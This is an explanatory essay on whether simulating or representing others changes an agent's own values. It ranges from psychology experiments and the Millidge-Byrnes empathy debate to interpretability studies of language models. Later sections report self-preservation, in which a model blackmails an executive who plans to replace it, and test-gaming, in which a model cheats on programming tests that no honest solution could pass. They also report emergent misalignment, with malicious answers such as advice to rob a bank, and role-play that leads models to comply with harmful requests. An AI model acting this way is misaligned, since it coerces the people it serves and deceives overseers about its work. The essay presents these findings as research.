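Rubin-McGregor and colleagues mention an experiment in which people imagined themselves drinking soda and then gave higher estimates of how much soda they drank, though they hadn't necessarily drunk more or wanted to. Similarly, in the studies of imagining others, participants rated how past events had felt and what they themselves were like, but nobody tested whether they wanted anything different or behaved differently afterward. Of the four outcomes in the chocolate example, these studies show a change in what people believe about themselves. Rubin-McGregor and colleagues note that self-ratings generally moved by only about 2 points out of 100, and that effects on lasting attitudes and behavior remain to be tested.

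Even people's beliefs about themselves may change only superficially. *Effects of Reflective Processes on Social Emotional Trait Development* (Küchler, 2025) reports an experiment with 231 adults in which people compared themselves with others or with their own past. Their descriptions of their own traits changed, but neither kind of comparison predicted changes on an implicit measure, which doesn't rely on self-description. Comparing oneself with someone isn't the same as imagining being them, but the result is a reason not to treat a questionnaire as a measure of motives.

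Still, if Maya starts to remember last year's gnocchi as better than it was, she has a reason to order it again. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence that mistaken beliefs can have this kind of effect. People in virtual reality also tend to act in keeping with the character whose body they have been given. *Exercising With Embodied Young Avatars* cites a meta-analysis of 46 experiments that found small to medium effects, and a study in which people given taller avatars later negotiated more aggressively face to face. One explanation is that they came to see themselves differently. But they had played a character rather than tried to predict one, and nobody had told them what the character wanted.

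The best behavioral evidence in Smith and Mackie's review comes from a choice between two teas labeled only in Korean. Participants watched another person choose one and then chose for themselves. They were more likely to copy the choice when they were alone, and they tended to pick the other tea when the person was watching. Learning can explain this, because someone else's choice is evidence about a tea one can't identify, but a wish for approval can't. In another study, people persisted longer at math if they shared a birthday with a stranger who had written about doing well in it. That looks more like a change in motivation, but participants read the stranger's account and weren't asked to predict anything.

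There is more evidence about the effects of imagining *oneself* doing something. Ryan, O'Connor and colleagues (2023) cite studies linking imagined voting to actual voting, and imagined helping to the amount people donate. For imagining someone else, Meyer and colleagues cite a study in which people became more willing to help after picturing a helpful person, especially one similar to themselves, but the study measured intentions rather than behavior.

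Imagining an experience can also satisfy the desire for similar ones, much as having the experience would, according to research that Meyer and colleagues mention. So after her month of imagining chocolate, Nora could be more convinced that she likes it but less inclined to eat any.

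## Whether shared representations make one agent value another's good

In 2023, the researcher Beren Millidge argued that animals, and perhaps some AI systems, care about others by default because of how they store what they know. Unlike the argument from simulation, this one doesn't require them to imagine being someone else. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher interested in the brain's social instincts, rejected it a year later. Both wrote about *reinforcement learning*, in which a learner adjusts its behavior to get more reward, such as food for a rat or points for a computer program.

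### How a selfish learner might value someone else's meal

No animal can try every situation to find out how rewarding it is. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (Millidge, 2023) argues that the brain therefore learns a *reward predictor*, which estimates a situation's reward from the brain's representation of it. Animals need these estimates to plan, because planning means comparing situations that haven't happened yet.

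An efficient brain represents similar things in similar ways, so it will probably store "I eat" and "you eat" close together. If an animal's reward predictor has learned only from the animal's own meals, it will then predict some reward from another's meal too. The animal ends up valuing the other's meal even though its own rewards are entirely selfish. Millidge calls this overgeneralization "proto-empathy".

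A brain that shared no representations between itself and others would need one concept of eating for itself and another for everyone else, and likewise for every other action and feeling. Millidge estimates that this would take at least twice the storage and twice the experience. On his view, mirror neurons need no special explanation, because an efficient brain should contain neurons that represent an action regardless of who performs it.

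In this account, the learner's new motive does not come from simulating another person. Millidge treats working out what others believe and want as a separate ability, which a perfectly callous agent could use to exploit people. The learner also comes to value *your* eating, which is closer to concern for you than a copy of your motive would be.

But this concern would follow the learner's own tastes. Maya hates blue cheese, so if her brain stores "Tom eats Gorgonzola" close to "I eat Gorgonzola", her predictor will give his dinner a low score even though he enjoys it. She could be pleased for him only if her brain also stored his enjoyment close to her own, and if that raised the score more than the cheese lowered it. This is possible, because Millidge's argument covers feelings as well as actions. But she still would not start to like blue cheese, because the predictor applies her values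 to Tom without adopting his.

If Millidge is right, empathy should come in degrees and be stronger toward those who resemble us. He points out that people empathize more with members of their own group and with species more closely related to humans. He also cites a study of Israeli and Palestinian teenagers, whose brain responses showed empathy toward both sides at first, then suppression of it toward the other side. This suggests that people learn to hold back a response that starts automatically. However, these findings don't show that empathy is a by-product of efficient storage, because natural selection could have produced a similar pattern by building a mechanism for caring about others, which people then learn to restrain.

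### Tofu and feta

Byrnes (2024), in *Against empathy-by-default*, objects that people easily form separate feelings about things that resemble each other. Tofu and feta are both food and look similar, but liking tofu doesn't make an adult like feta. People can likewise feel differently about eating tofu and watching a friend eat it, because only eating it involves chewing and relieves hunger. A brain that couldn't tell these situations apart would constantly make bad predictions.

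The brain has to represent the difference between self and other anyway, so the reward predictor can learn to use it. In a comment on Millidge's post, Byrnes gives the example of someone whose brain predicts a reward whenever another person eats chocolate. The prediction is wrong because the observer gets no chocolate, and each such error lowers the reward predicted next time.

### A learner with two weights

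A very small reward predictor can show how both arguments work. It values a meal with the formula

V = w₁ × (someone is eating) + w₂ × (I am eating)

Each description in parentheses counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it isn't, so the learner values its own meals at w₁ + w₂ and another's at w₁. Suppose both weights start at zero and each of its own meals brings a reward of 1. After every meal, the learner adds a quarter of its prediction's shortfall to the weight of each description that was true.

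At its first meal, the learner predicts 0 and gets 1, so both weights rise to 0.25. At the second, it predicts 0.5, and both rise to 0.375. The weights settle at 0.5 each because both descriptions are true of every meal the learner eats. It now predicts the value of its own meals correctly, but it also values another's meal at 0.5, although it has never gained anything from one.

Any two weights that add up to 1 would predict the learner's own meals equally well. They could even be 0 for the description that fits anyone's meal and 1 for the one that specifies who is eating, which would make another's meal worthless. The weights split evenly because both start at zero and there is one description of each kind. If three descriptions fit anyone's meal and only one specified who was eating, all four weights would settle at 0.25, and another's meal would be worth 0.75. This illustrates Millidge's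 point that more value carries over between situations that have more in common.

Now suppose the learner also sees others eat and gets no reward when they do. The first time, it predicts 0.5 and gets 0, so w₁ falls to 0.375. Its own next meal is slightly better than predicted, which raises both weights a little. If the two kinds of meal keep alternating, the value it predicts for another's meal falls to about 0.13 after ten of each and about 0.04 after twenty. Only w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 predict both kinds correctly, and the learner ends up close to these weights. Byrnes's objection therefore works in this example, as long as the learner can observe that it gets no reward when others eat.

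The learner also never needed two separate concepts of eating. It can keep using the first description to predict that food will disappear or that the dishes will need washing, whoever eats. To separate the values, it only had to add whose meal it was. Millidge's efficiency argument makes it unlikely that a brain would duplicate all its concepts, but a brain can avoid the error with a much smaller addition, something like the mark that Goldman's simulators put on another person's states.

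### What could keep the error alive

The learner would go on valuing other people's meals if it never found out that they bring it no reward. A program would likewise keep its errors if its designers stopped training it too early. Corrections can also be too weak to matter. Byrnes says he still cringes a bit when he sees someone punched in the stomach. He suggests that tensing up unnecessarily does very little harm, while failing to tense before a real blow can cause serious injury. Even if a flash in the corner of the eye precedes a blow only 2 percent of the time, it makes sense to cringe every time, so the brain should learn very little from false alarms. He thinks the brain judges whether something is good or bad much more carefully.

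The error could also persist if the learner had too little capacity to represent whose meal it was. If it had only the first weight, and half the meals it saw were its own, its best estimate would be 0.5 for every meal. But it would then undervalue its own food by half, so it would gain a lot from any spare capacity that let it tell its own meals from another's.

Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, found something like this shared representation in small neural networks that played a game about a frog and a toad. When the two characters' fortunes depended on each other, networks of a suitable size developed units that responded similarly to their own character's distress and the other's. Wyrick argues that much larger networks can memorize each situation separately, so they have less need for shared units. However, the game was designed to encourage cooperation, so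 the networks may have learned to help for reasons unrelated to the shared units. A brain or a large network is also unlikely to lack the capacity to represent whose distress it is, because this takes very little.

The remaining possibility is that some mechanism protects the error from correction. In the comments on his post, Millidge answers the chocolate objection first by saying that the effect often does fade, since people lose a lot of empathy with age and experience and become desensitized to things they see repeatedly. He also suggests that the brain may use the mistaken prediction as a signal. Another system could check whether the person eating is a friend or an enemy and add a reward or a penalty, which would produce shared happiness for a friend and schadenfreude for an enemy. Byrnes had similarly suggested that the brain detects when a thought is about someone else's feelings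 and then withholds the correction.

If a mechanism of this kind supplied a reward of 0.5 whenever a friend ate, the two-weight learner would have no error to correct, and w₁ would stay at 0.5. But then the overlap would only have produced the initial concern, and the mechanism would be maintaining it.

By this point the two agree on much. Byrnes accepts that the brain uses some of the same neurons to think about Ahmed eating tofu as about eating it oneself, and that this overlap in meaning lasts. He also accepts that the overlap may briefly extend to value in early childhood. A baby who likes hugs might feel good seeing someone else hugged, but Byrnes expects experience to correct the mistake within minutes. Millidge agrees that strong optimization would probably remove the effect. He hopes AI designers could start from it and strengthen it through training, but he doesn't present it as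 a way to make AI safe on its own.

They still disagree about whether evolution mainly shaped existing empathy or had to build a mechanism to produce it. The two-weight example supports Byrnes's view. Adults have watched other people eat thousands of times without tasting anything, so if they still care whether a friend gets dinner, something other than overlap must explain it.

### Does simulating someone make a difference?

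The researcher Jan Kulveit commented on Byrnes's post that he had expected an argument for empathy much like the argument that simulating others changes one's motives. In his version, simulating other people activates some of the machinery behind our own goals and bodily feelings, so we feel something similar to what they feel.

Byrnes accepts that people simulate others by default, but denies that this motivates them. In his analogy, someone who loves tofu can work out how to pick up feta by thinking about how they pick up tofu, but this doesn't make feta any tastier to them. Another commenter replied that the pleasure of picking up tofu might well carry over. Byrnes answered that someone who enjoys the feeling of the fork sliding into tofu has good reason to expect the same from feta, but someone who wants the tofu only for its taste does not. He thinks the brain keeps track of why something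 feels good, and transfers the feeling only when the reason applies to the new case too.

That is what a good learner should do, but people may not always do it. In the experiments on patience, participants' preferences moved toward a partner's even when they knew the partner was a computer. Byrnes allows that an unpleasant thought about someone else might slightly influence motivation, but he considers this far too weak to explain why people endure torture or radically change their lives for others. The small shifts in the laboratory are compatible with his view, especially if they fade once the task ends.

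A commenter on Millidge's post raised another problem: if an agent reuses its own values to model someone who loves chocolate, it is more likely to start wanting chocolate itself than to start valuing the other person's enjoyment of it. It would then have copied a motive without gaining any concern for the other person. People can also avoid simulating anyone whose feelings would trouble them, just as someone who likes burgers may prefer not to think about the slaughterhouse.

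### When another person's joy pays

Byrnes himself explains this by innate social drives, which make some facts about other people rewarding in themselves. One is a drive to be liked and admired, which he thinks leads people to take pride in following the norms of those they respect. He continued this work in posts on the neuroscience of social instincts (November 2024) and on a drive he calls "Sympathy Reward" (November 2025). If a friend's meal really brings the two-weight learner a reward of 0.4, its weights settle at 0.4 and 0.6. Its valuing of the friend's meal is then not a mistake, and more experience won't change it.

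People might also learn to care about others' happiness because they often benefit from it. A commenter suggested that a child in a close community, whose caregivers are kinder when they are happy, might learn to value their happiness and keep the habit. Byrnes doubts that the habit would outlast the benefits. He points out that he wasn't allowed to drive as a child but didn't keep avoiding it once he was old enough.

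Psychologists at the University of Southern California have tested whether such learning can produce concern. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior*, a study led by Yi Zhang, describes four online experiments with 1,500 American adults. According to Wachtel's *How the Brain Learns to Care* (2025), participants watched a cartoon character go through everyday ups and downs, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bike. After each scene, a number on the screen showed what they themselves had gained or lost. Some participants' gains came with the character's happy moments, while others' came with the unhappy ones.

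Participants then saw the character in new scenes that brought them no reward. Those who had gained from its happiness reported more empathy for it and worked harder for rewards while looking at its positive emotions. In the last experiment, participants chose gift cards for the character, knowing which ones it would like. They sometimes lost points by choosing a card it liked. Those who had learned to associate its happiness with reward were still more likely to choose what it liked, or hesitated longer before choosing something else. Wachtel calls the effect subtle but meaningful.

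This looks like concern for the other, since participants gave up points so that the character could have what *it* liked. But overlap alone can't explain the result, because everyone saw the same kind of character and could presumably represent its joy equally well, yet the effect depended on whether that joy had come with gains for the participant. Participants had to understand how the character felt to learn to connect its happiness with their gains, but they came to care because of the gains.

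The effect outlasted the rewards, but a simple learner's weights would also persist for a while. In the example, another's meal kept some of its value through ten unrewarded meals. Byrnes thinks people drop such habits once the habits go unrewarded. To challenge this view, the researchers would have to show that participants still cared after a long series of scenes in which the character's happiness brought them no reward.

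### Predicting an opponent with one's own policy

AI researchers have built agents that predict others much as simulation theory describes. We can know how these agents do it because their designers can specify which parts the agent reuses and what its learning can change.

An early example comes from Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, who cite Gordon and Goldman as inspirations. Their agent has a *policy*, a neural network that chooses its moves in a simple game. The network takes in the state of the board and has two separate slots for goals, one for the agent's own goal and one for its guess about the other player's. To improve its guess, the agent does the following:

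1. It runs the same network from the other player's position, with the two goals swapped. Its guess about the other player's goal now goes in the slot for "my goal".
2. It compares the move this predicts with the move the other player actually made.
3. It adjusts the guess, and only the guess, to make the observed move more likely.
4. It puts the goals back in their usual slots and chooses its own move, taking the improved guess into account.

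The weights of the network change only at the end of each game, in response to the agent's own rewards.

Such an agent reuses its decision-making on another's goal, as the first two premises of the argument from simulation require. But modeling the other player can't change the agent's own goal, because the game fixes that goal and prediction errors change only the agent's guess about the other player's. The program keeps the two goals in separate slots, which serve the same purpose as Goldman's marks, and it never mixes them up. Premises 1 and 2 can therefore be true without premise 3. This example doesn't show whether the brain keeps people's goals apart as reliably.

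The agents' use of their knowledge about other players' goals depended on their rewards. In one game, two players competed for ingredients and only one could complete its recipe. The simulating agent used its knowledge of its opponents' goals to win about 75 to 80 percent of its games against agents of other designs. In another game, both players earned points for coins of either player's color and lost points for coins of a third color. The simulating agents in that game collected more coins of their partner's color than of the third color.

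One of the rival designs comes closer to testing for spillover. It used the same layers of its network to choose its own moves and to predict its partner's, and its prediction errors changed those layers. It predicted about half of the partner's moves correctly, but it collected no more coins of the partner's color than of the third color, even though coins of the partner's color would have earned it points. So learning to predict a partner with shared layers did not noticeably shift its behavior toward the partner's goal. But it had no explicit representation of that goal, and might not have inferred which color its partner wanted.

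An agent could still become more like those it models in some ways if prediction errors changed the weights it uses for its own decisions. For instance, after predicting hasty players, it might play more hastily itself but still want the same coins. That would resemble the shifts in people's patience.

### Turning licorice into chocolate

Raileanu and colleagues' agent can only recognize goals it knows how to pursue itself. In *EMOTE*, Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2024) tried to overcome this limit with an agent that translates another agent's situation into its own terms. In their example, someone who loves chocolate and dislikes licorice understands another person's pleasure in licorice by imagining it as chocolate.

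In one design, a network redraws the scene that the other agent sees. A copy of the learner's own value function, which estimates how much reward each action will lead to, evaluates the redrawn scene. The network learns to change the scene as little as possible while making the other agent's action look like what the learner would do. For example, if the other agent goes after green pellets and the learner collects red ones, the network redraws the green pellets as red.

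Only the redrawing network learns from watching the other agent, so the learner's values don't change. If this translation did give the learner any desire, it would be for chocolate, not licorice.

The learners became more considerate, but only because the designers made another agent's estimated rewards part of the learner's own. In one game, a selfish learner that ignored the other agent opened a door for it 44 percent of the time, compared with 99 and 83 percent for two versions of EMOTE. In another, where the learner could earn points by harming the other agent, the rate of harm was 50 percent for the selfish learner and 24 and 17 percent for the two versions of EMOTE. The selfish learner had neither the model of the other agent nor the added reward, so these comparisons don't separate their effects.

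Yoshida and Man (2025) did separate them in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. Their agents have to keep their energy close to a healthy level and are rewarded for reducing their *drive*, a measure of how far their energy is from that level. In one environment, one agent can reach food and its partner can't. The agent can eat the food or carry it to the partner, and a run ends when either one's energy leaves the safe range.

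The agent can't see its partner's energy directly. It sees an outward expression, which its own body produces in the same way, so it learns to work out its own energy from its own expression and then applies what it has learned to its partner. This is a form of mindreading that starts from the self. In one condition, the agent received its estimate of the partner's energy only as information. In another, the estimate also changed its drive:

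D = own drive + 0.5 × partner's estimated drive

When the agent only had information about its partner's need, it didn't learn to share, and runs lasted about 340 steps on average. Runs lasted about 2,150 steps when the partner's need counted toward the agent's own drive, and about 2,800 when the agent had both the information and the shared drive. Yoshida and Man had not expected that even an agent that had never learned to read expressions would keep its partner alive for much longer if its drive included its untrained estimate of the partner's need. Having a stake in the partner's condition mattered more for helping than understanding that condition well.

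The experiment is only a limited test of Millidge's argument, because the agent received its own energy and its partner's as separate inputs, with no overlap to separate. But it does show that an agent can use its own states to infer another's need and remain indifferent to that need.

### Separate models and spare copies

Some recent designs don't use the agent's own policy to predict others. Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that Raileanu and colleagues' method needs a fixed list of possible goals, which many environments don't provide. They instead train separate networks to predict what an opponent will do and see, how the game will develop, and how much reward the agent itself will get. The policy uses their outputs, but each network learns only from its own prediction errors. This design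 is closer to theory-theory, and its agent matched or beat the best existing methods in several games, so reusing one's own decision-making is evidently not the only efficient way to model others.

*A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) proposes that when machines have no evidence about others, they should use their own thinking to simulate them, much as Gordon thinks people do by default.

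In *Artificial Empathy*, Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026) use an agent's own network to identify which things in an environment are agents. They trained one agent to collect food on a 15-by-15 grid and another to reach the lower-left edge. A copy of the food collector's network then observed the second agent alongside a decoy that moved at random. The copy adjusted its weights to explain what it observed, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. After 35 rounds of the edge game, it played far better than chance and almost as well as the agent it had observed.

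The copy had to change how it valued different positions on the grid, because food no longer mattered and the edge did. The copy resembles Heal's spare mind, except that it starts out identical to the original network. Kuhn and colleagues describe the task so far as "purely epistemic", meaning that the system only works out what the other agent is trying to do. They hope to combine the two agents' policies later, so that the system also acts on the other's behalf. Until then, the food collector's own values stay the same because the learning happens in a copy. If the researchers had let the original network learn from the edge-seeker in the same way, its values would have changed.

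## Language models that represent many characters in one network

The food collector kept its own values because a copy of its network did the learning. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no such copy. Their developers first train a network to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, much of it by or about people who want very different things. They then train the same network to answer users as a helpful character, usually called the Assistant. The same *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, therefore predict what a murderer in a novel will do next and produce the Assistant's replies.

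Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, compare the model to an author and the Assistant to one of the author's characters. Representing desperation helps a model predict a desperate character's next line, and the model might use the same representation when the Assistant runs into trouble. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) similarly describes a model that contains many possible characters, one of which is given a special place by later training. Researchers can look inside a language model, but they can't look inside Maya's head to see whether Tom's love of blue cheese passes through the processes that choose her dinner.

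### What each account predicts

As a model processes text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers called *activations*. Many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers, and the activations lie further along that direction when the concept is relevant. Researchers call these directions *features* or *vectors*. They can also *steer* the model by pushing the activations along a direction to see how its output changes.

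If the model works as simulation theory says people do, the features that represent a character's values should also influence the model's own conduct. Adding a direction found in the model's activations on stories about reckless people, while the Assistant is making a choice, should then make the Assistant reckless. If the model works as theory-theory says, it should represent "Tom wants gnocchi" as a fact about Tom and use it to answer questions about him. Changing that representation would change the model's predictions about Tom but not its own choices.

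A model could use one representation of wanting gnocchi for every character and add a label for whose desire it is, much as simulators in Goldman's theory mark imagined states. Steering shows only that a feature can affect conduct when a researcher artificially activates it. For spillover to occur, modeling a character would have to activate the feature while the model is speaking as itself.

### Directions taken from stories

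Sofroniew and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for shared features. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations over the stories about one emotion, such as desperation, and subtracted the average for all emotions. The resulting direction for desperation came entirely from fictional characters.

They then had the Assistant choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and turned its choices into scores with the Elo system, which ranks chess players by their results. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points. On the usual Elo scale, the Assistant would then choose that activity about 77 percent of the time over one that previously had the same score. The "hostile" direction lowered scores by 303 points,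 which would make the Assistant choose the activity only about 15 percent of the time.

Sofroniew and colleagues added the direction to the description of the activity, so they may have changed how the activity seemed to the model rather than what the model prefers. Maya would also choose differently if somebody told her that the gnocchi now came without cheese.

Their next experiment is harder to explain this way. In a fictional scenario, the Assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to replace it with another AI system. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22 percent of trials. Steering the model toward desperation, with a push 5 percent as large as its typical activations, raised this rate to 72 percent, and an equal push toward calm lowered it to zero. The researchers also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests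 that no honest solution could pass. It cheated about 5 percent of the time when they strongly suppressed desperation and about 70 percent of the time when they strongly amplified it.

Directions derived from stories about other people therefore changed what the Assistant did, as simulation theory would predict. But desperation isn't a desire for anything in particular. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, a 2026 reply, makes a related objection. In people and animals, an emotion also reorganizes attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, and the paper finds no such reorganization in Claude. The results are better evidence that the model shares general states between characters than that it shares particular tastes.

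In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) report a shared feature that is closer to a set of values. The feature, which they named "toxic persona", is a direction in the model GPT-4o that is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. When they amplified it, the model answered ordinary questions like a comically evil character. Suppressing it also reduced malicious behavior in versions of the model that had become malicious through training.

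Also in 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *persona vectors*, a simpler way to find such directions. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait. The model produces some answers that show the trait and others that don't, and the persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations for the two sets. Developers can use it to monitor the trait or to steer the model away from it. *SYNC* (2026) lists evil, a tendency to invent facts, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the original traits.

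Persona vectors come from the model's own answers, so they don't by themselves reveal anything about other characters. But *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) includes a suggestive example in which the evil vector changed a third person in the text, not only the character of the speaker. When researchers amplified the vector while a model continued a sentence about a man named Alex, whom somebody had hurt, the model turned Alex into a psychopath who tortures people for fun.

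### Whoever is speaking now

If a model uses the same features to represent every character's emotions, it needs some way to keep a user's fear from making the Assistant frightened too. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for one in dialogues where the human's and the AI's emotions varied independently, so an excited human might talk to a melancholy AI. They searched for the directions that represented the human's and the AI's emotions during each speaker's turn.

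The direction for the AI's sadness while the AI was speaking nearly matched the one for the human's sadness while the human was speaking. But the directions for the present speaker's sadness and the other speaker's sadness were almost at right angles, so moving along one hardly changes the other. The pattern stayed the same when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2".

The model therefore seems to have one set of emotion representations for whoever is speaking and another for the other party, with neither reserved for the Assistant. This resembles Gordon's claim that when a chess player imagines being his opponent, "I" refers to the opponent. The separation between the two sets also works as a form of quarantine, because the model represents a user's panic along a different direction from the one that would make the Assistant panic. In eight messages where a good reply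 called for a different emotion from the user's, the emotions measured at the end of the message correlated only weakly with those measured just before the reply (r = 0.11).

The separation is incomplete. The directions for the other speaker's emotions also reflect how the present speaker might react to them. The directions from the original stories, which were about third parties, were more similar to those for the present speaker's emotions than to those for the other speaker's. A story character's emotions might therefore influence the Assistant's conduct more easily than the user's emotions do.

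Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found a partial separation for generosity too. In Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, they found two overlapping vectors, one for behaving altruistically and one for expecting altruism from others. In a game where the model could share $100 with another player, it gave away $15 on average, and up to $55 when they amplified the altruism vector. When the model had to predict how much the other player would give, the expectation vector shifted its predictions more reliably than the altruism vector did. A better test for spillover would be to amplify the expectation vector and see whether the model gives away more of its own money.

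### Filing beliefs under names

The clearest evidence of separate bookkeeping concerns beliefs. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, wrote simple stories in which two people fill two containers without seeing what the other does. Bob might fill one with beer and Carla another with coffee. They then asked what one of them believed a container held, and studied 80 cases that the model had answered correctly. Their three models, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-405B, all seemed to use the same procedure:

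1. The model numbers the people, the containers and the drinks in the order in which they appear.
2. At the word for each drink, it stores the numbers of the person and container that go with it.
3. When a question names Carla and her container, it uses their numbers to find the number of the right drink.
4. It uses that number to look up the word "coffee".

To test this, the researchers transplanted Llama-3-70B's activations from a source story into a target story. The first drink mentioned was "tea" in the source story, where it was the right answer, and "beer" in the target story. "Beer" was the wrong answer in both. Transplanting activations from the late layers made the model answer "tea" in the target story, but transplanting them from the middle layers made it answer "beer". The middle layers must therefore have carried something like "the first drink" instead of the drink itself.

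This looks much like the metarepresentation that theory-theorists describe. The model stores a belief with a label for the character who holds it and retrieves the belief when asked about it, with no sign that it adopts the belief in pretense. When a story says that Bob can see what Carla does, the model uses another label to add Carla's actions to what Bob knows.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found that language models use partly shared mechanisms to represent a character's beliefs and reality. They gave models prompts in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. The same small part of the activations controlled the color in both answers, and an intervention trained to change answers about Anna's belief worked about 90 percent as well on answers about the real cup. Separate mechanisms, which they call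 routers, selected which color to report. In one model, removing the router for beliefs reduced correct answers about Anna from 96 percent to zero, while removing the other router made almost no difference.

In this arrangement, quarantine depends more on retrieval than on storage. A failure would resemble the missing tag that De Vignemont and Mercier describe, since the model would have the right color but attribute it to the wrong person. *Mechanist* (2026) draws a similar comparison for two sets of *attention heads*, the parts of a network that carry information between words. When one set fails, another person's belief distorts the model's factual judgments, as in altercentric bias. When the other fails, the model's own knowledge overrides the other person's belief, as in egocentric bias. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models also represent other people's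 beliefs less stably than what is actually true, and even irrelevant changes in wording can disturb their representations of those beliefs.

None of this tracking involves desires. A model can track who thinks the cup is blue without any process like decision-making, just as Maya can predict a friend's answer to a sum by doing the sum herself. To extend the result to values, researchers would need to find where a model stores "Tom loves blue cheese", change it, and check whether the Assistant's own recommendations change too.

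The two lines of evidence could both be right, because a model might store people's beliefs by name but use shared features to represent their feelings and character. Samuel and colleagues suggested much the same division for humans. In Goldman's account, introspection comes before attributing mental states to others, but *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model's ability to report on its own internal states may have developed from mechanisms for predicting what characters would say about theirs.

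### Spillover within a conversation

A language model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so any effect of modeling a character depends on the text of that conversation and does not carry over to a new one.

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers measured how far a role can move a model from its usual Assistant persona. They combined 275 roles with 10 harmless questions and followed each answer with harmful requests, such as one for help with a ransomware attack. Models that had stayed close to the Assistant persona when answering the harmless question very rarely complied with the harmful request. Models that had moved away were more likely to comply, but this depended on the role. For example, models playing demons complied more often than models playing angels, although the two roles are about equally far from the Assistant.

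The demon's values evidently affected what the model did next, but the instruction to be a demon was still in the conversation, so the model may still have been playing the role. To show that the demon's values carried over to the Assistant, researchers would have to end the role, ask for the Assistant's own choice, and compare it with the choice made after the model had only read about demons.

Playing a character and writing about one also differ inside the network. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that a model playing a role keeps a core of features associated with the Assistant, and that these features are missing when it writes a story about a character. If the Assistant is partly present in every role, playing a role may affect the Assistant more directly than writing a story does.

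Role-play seems to have less effect on what a model represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures, such as Darwin, and tested claims that those figures would have accepted but that are now known to be false. They measured what the model itself represented as true with a simple classifier, trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's activations. Given only a written description of the role, Llama 3.3 70B identified as the character every time, but what it represented as true hardly changed. The model's beliefs were therefore well quarantined from the character's, at least when the whole conversation made the role-play clear.

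### Spillover through training

Training changes the weights, so its effects can appear in every later conversation. In 2025, Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, a result they called *emergent misalignment*. (A model is misaligned, roughly, if it pursues aims that its developers and users don't want it to have.)

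Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice about health, law and other subjects. One model had learned only to give bad advice about car maintenance, but when asked for quick ways to make money, it first suggested robbing a bank. To find out why, Wang's team compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after training, and steered the model with the thousand that had increased most. Of the ten with the strongest effects, the toxic persona feature influenced misalignment most, and most of the others related to sarcasm or fiction.

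They propose that a model learns many personas from its original training text, including bad ones. A bad character is more likely than a good one to give someone flawed code, so training on flawed code strengthens the features of bad characters, and the model then shows those characters' other traits too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models, and amplifying just one could cause up to 62 percent of an ordinary model's answers to be misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

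A model could in principle learn to write flawed code and change nothing else. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, got a model to learn only this by adding a penalty to its training. Without the penalty, the model changed more broadly, because the broad change fitted the training data better and was harder to disturb. As with the two-weight learner that valued other people's meals, nothing in that training limited how far the lesson applied.

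In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) concluded that this effect is fundamentally different from a change of persona. They could predict how malicious an answer would be from how closely the question resembled the training data in the original model's activations (the average correlation between distance and malice was −0.73), and they found no general direction for misalignment that carried over from one model to another. Wang and colleagues found the same feature in every misaligned model they looked inside, but all of these were versions of GPT-4o. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the persona account some support from smaller models. Training on an evil character's answers made them consistently malicious, while training on bad advice had almost no effect.

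Text about AI systems comes closer than flawed code to describing somebody's values. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied how much of the text described well or badly behaved AI. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. Later training to be a good assistant weakened these effects but didn't remove them. However, instead of copying anyone's motives, the models may have learned what AI systems are like and, being AI systems themselves, behaved accordingly. That would be more like Nora coming to think of herself as a chocolate lover.

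Stories about humans avoid this problem. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained Kimi-K2.6, an open Chinese model, to write 4,000 short stories in which one person helps another with a task. In one set of stories, the helper's body language suggested a liking for spreadsheets and a dislike of comforting people, and in another set it suggested the opposite. The helpers never stated a preference and always gave good advice. The researchers then asked the Assistant, in ordinary conversations, which kind of task it would choose:

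| Stories in training | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting books and films |
|---|---|---|
| Helper likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| No preference suggested | 43% | 36% |
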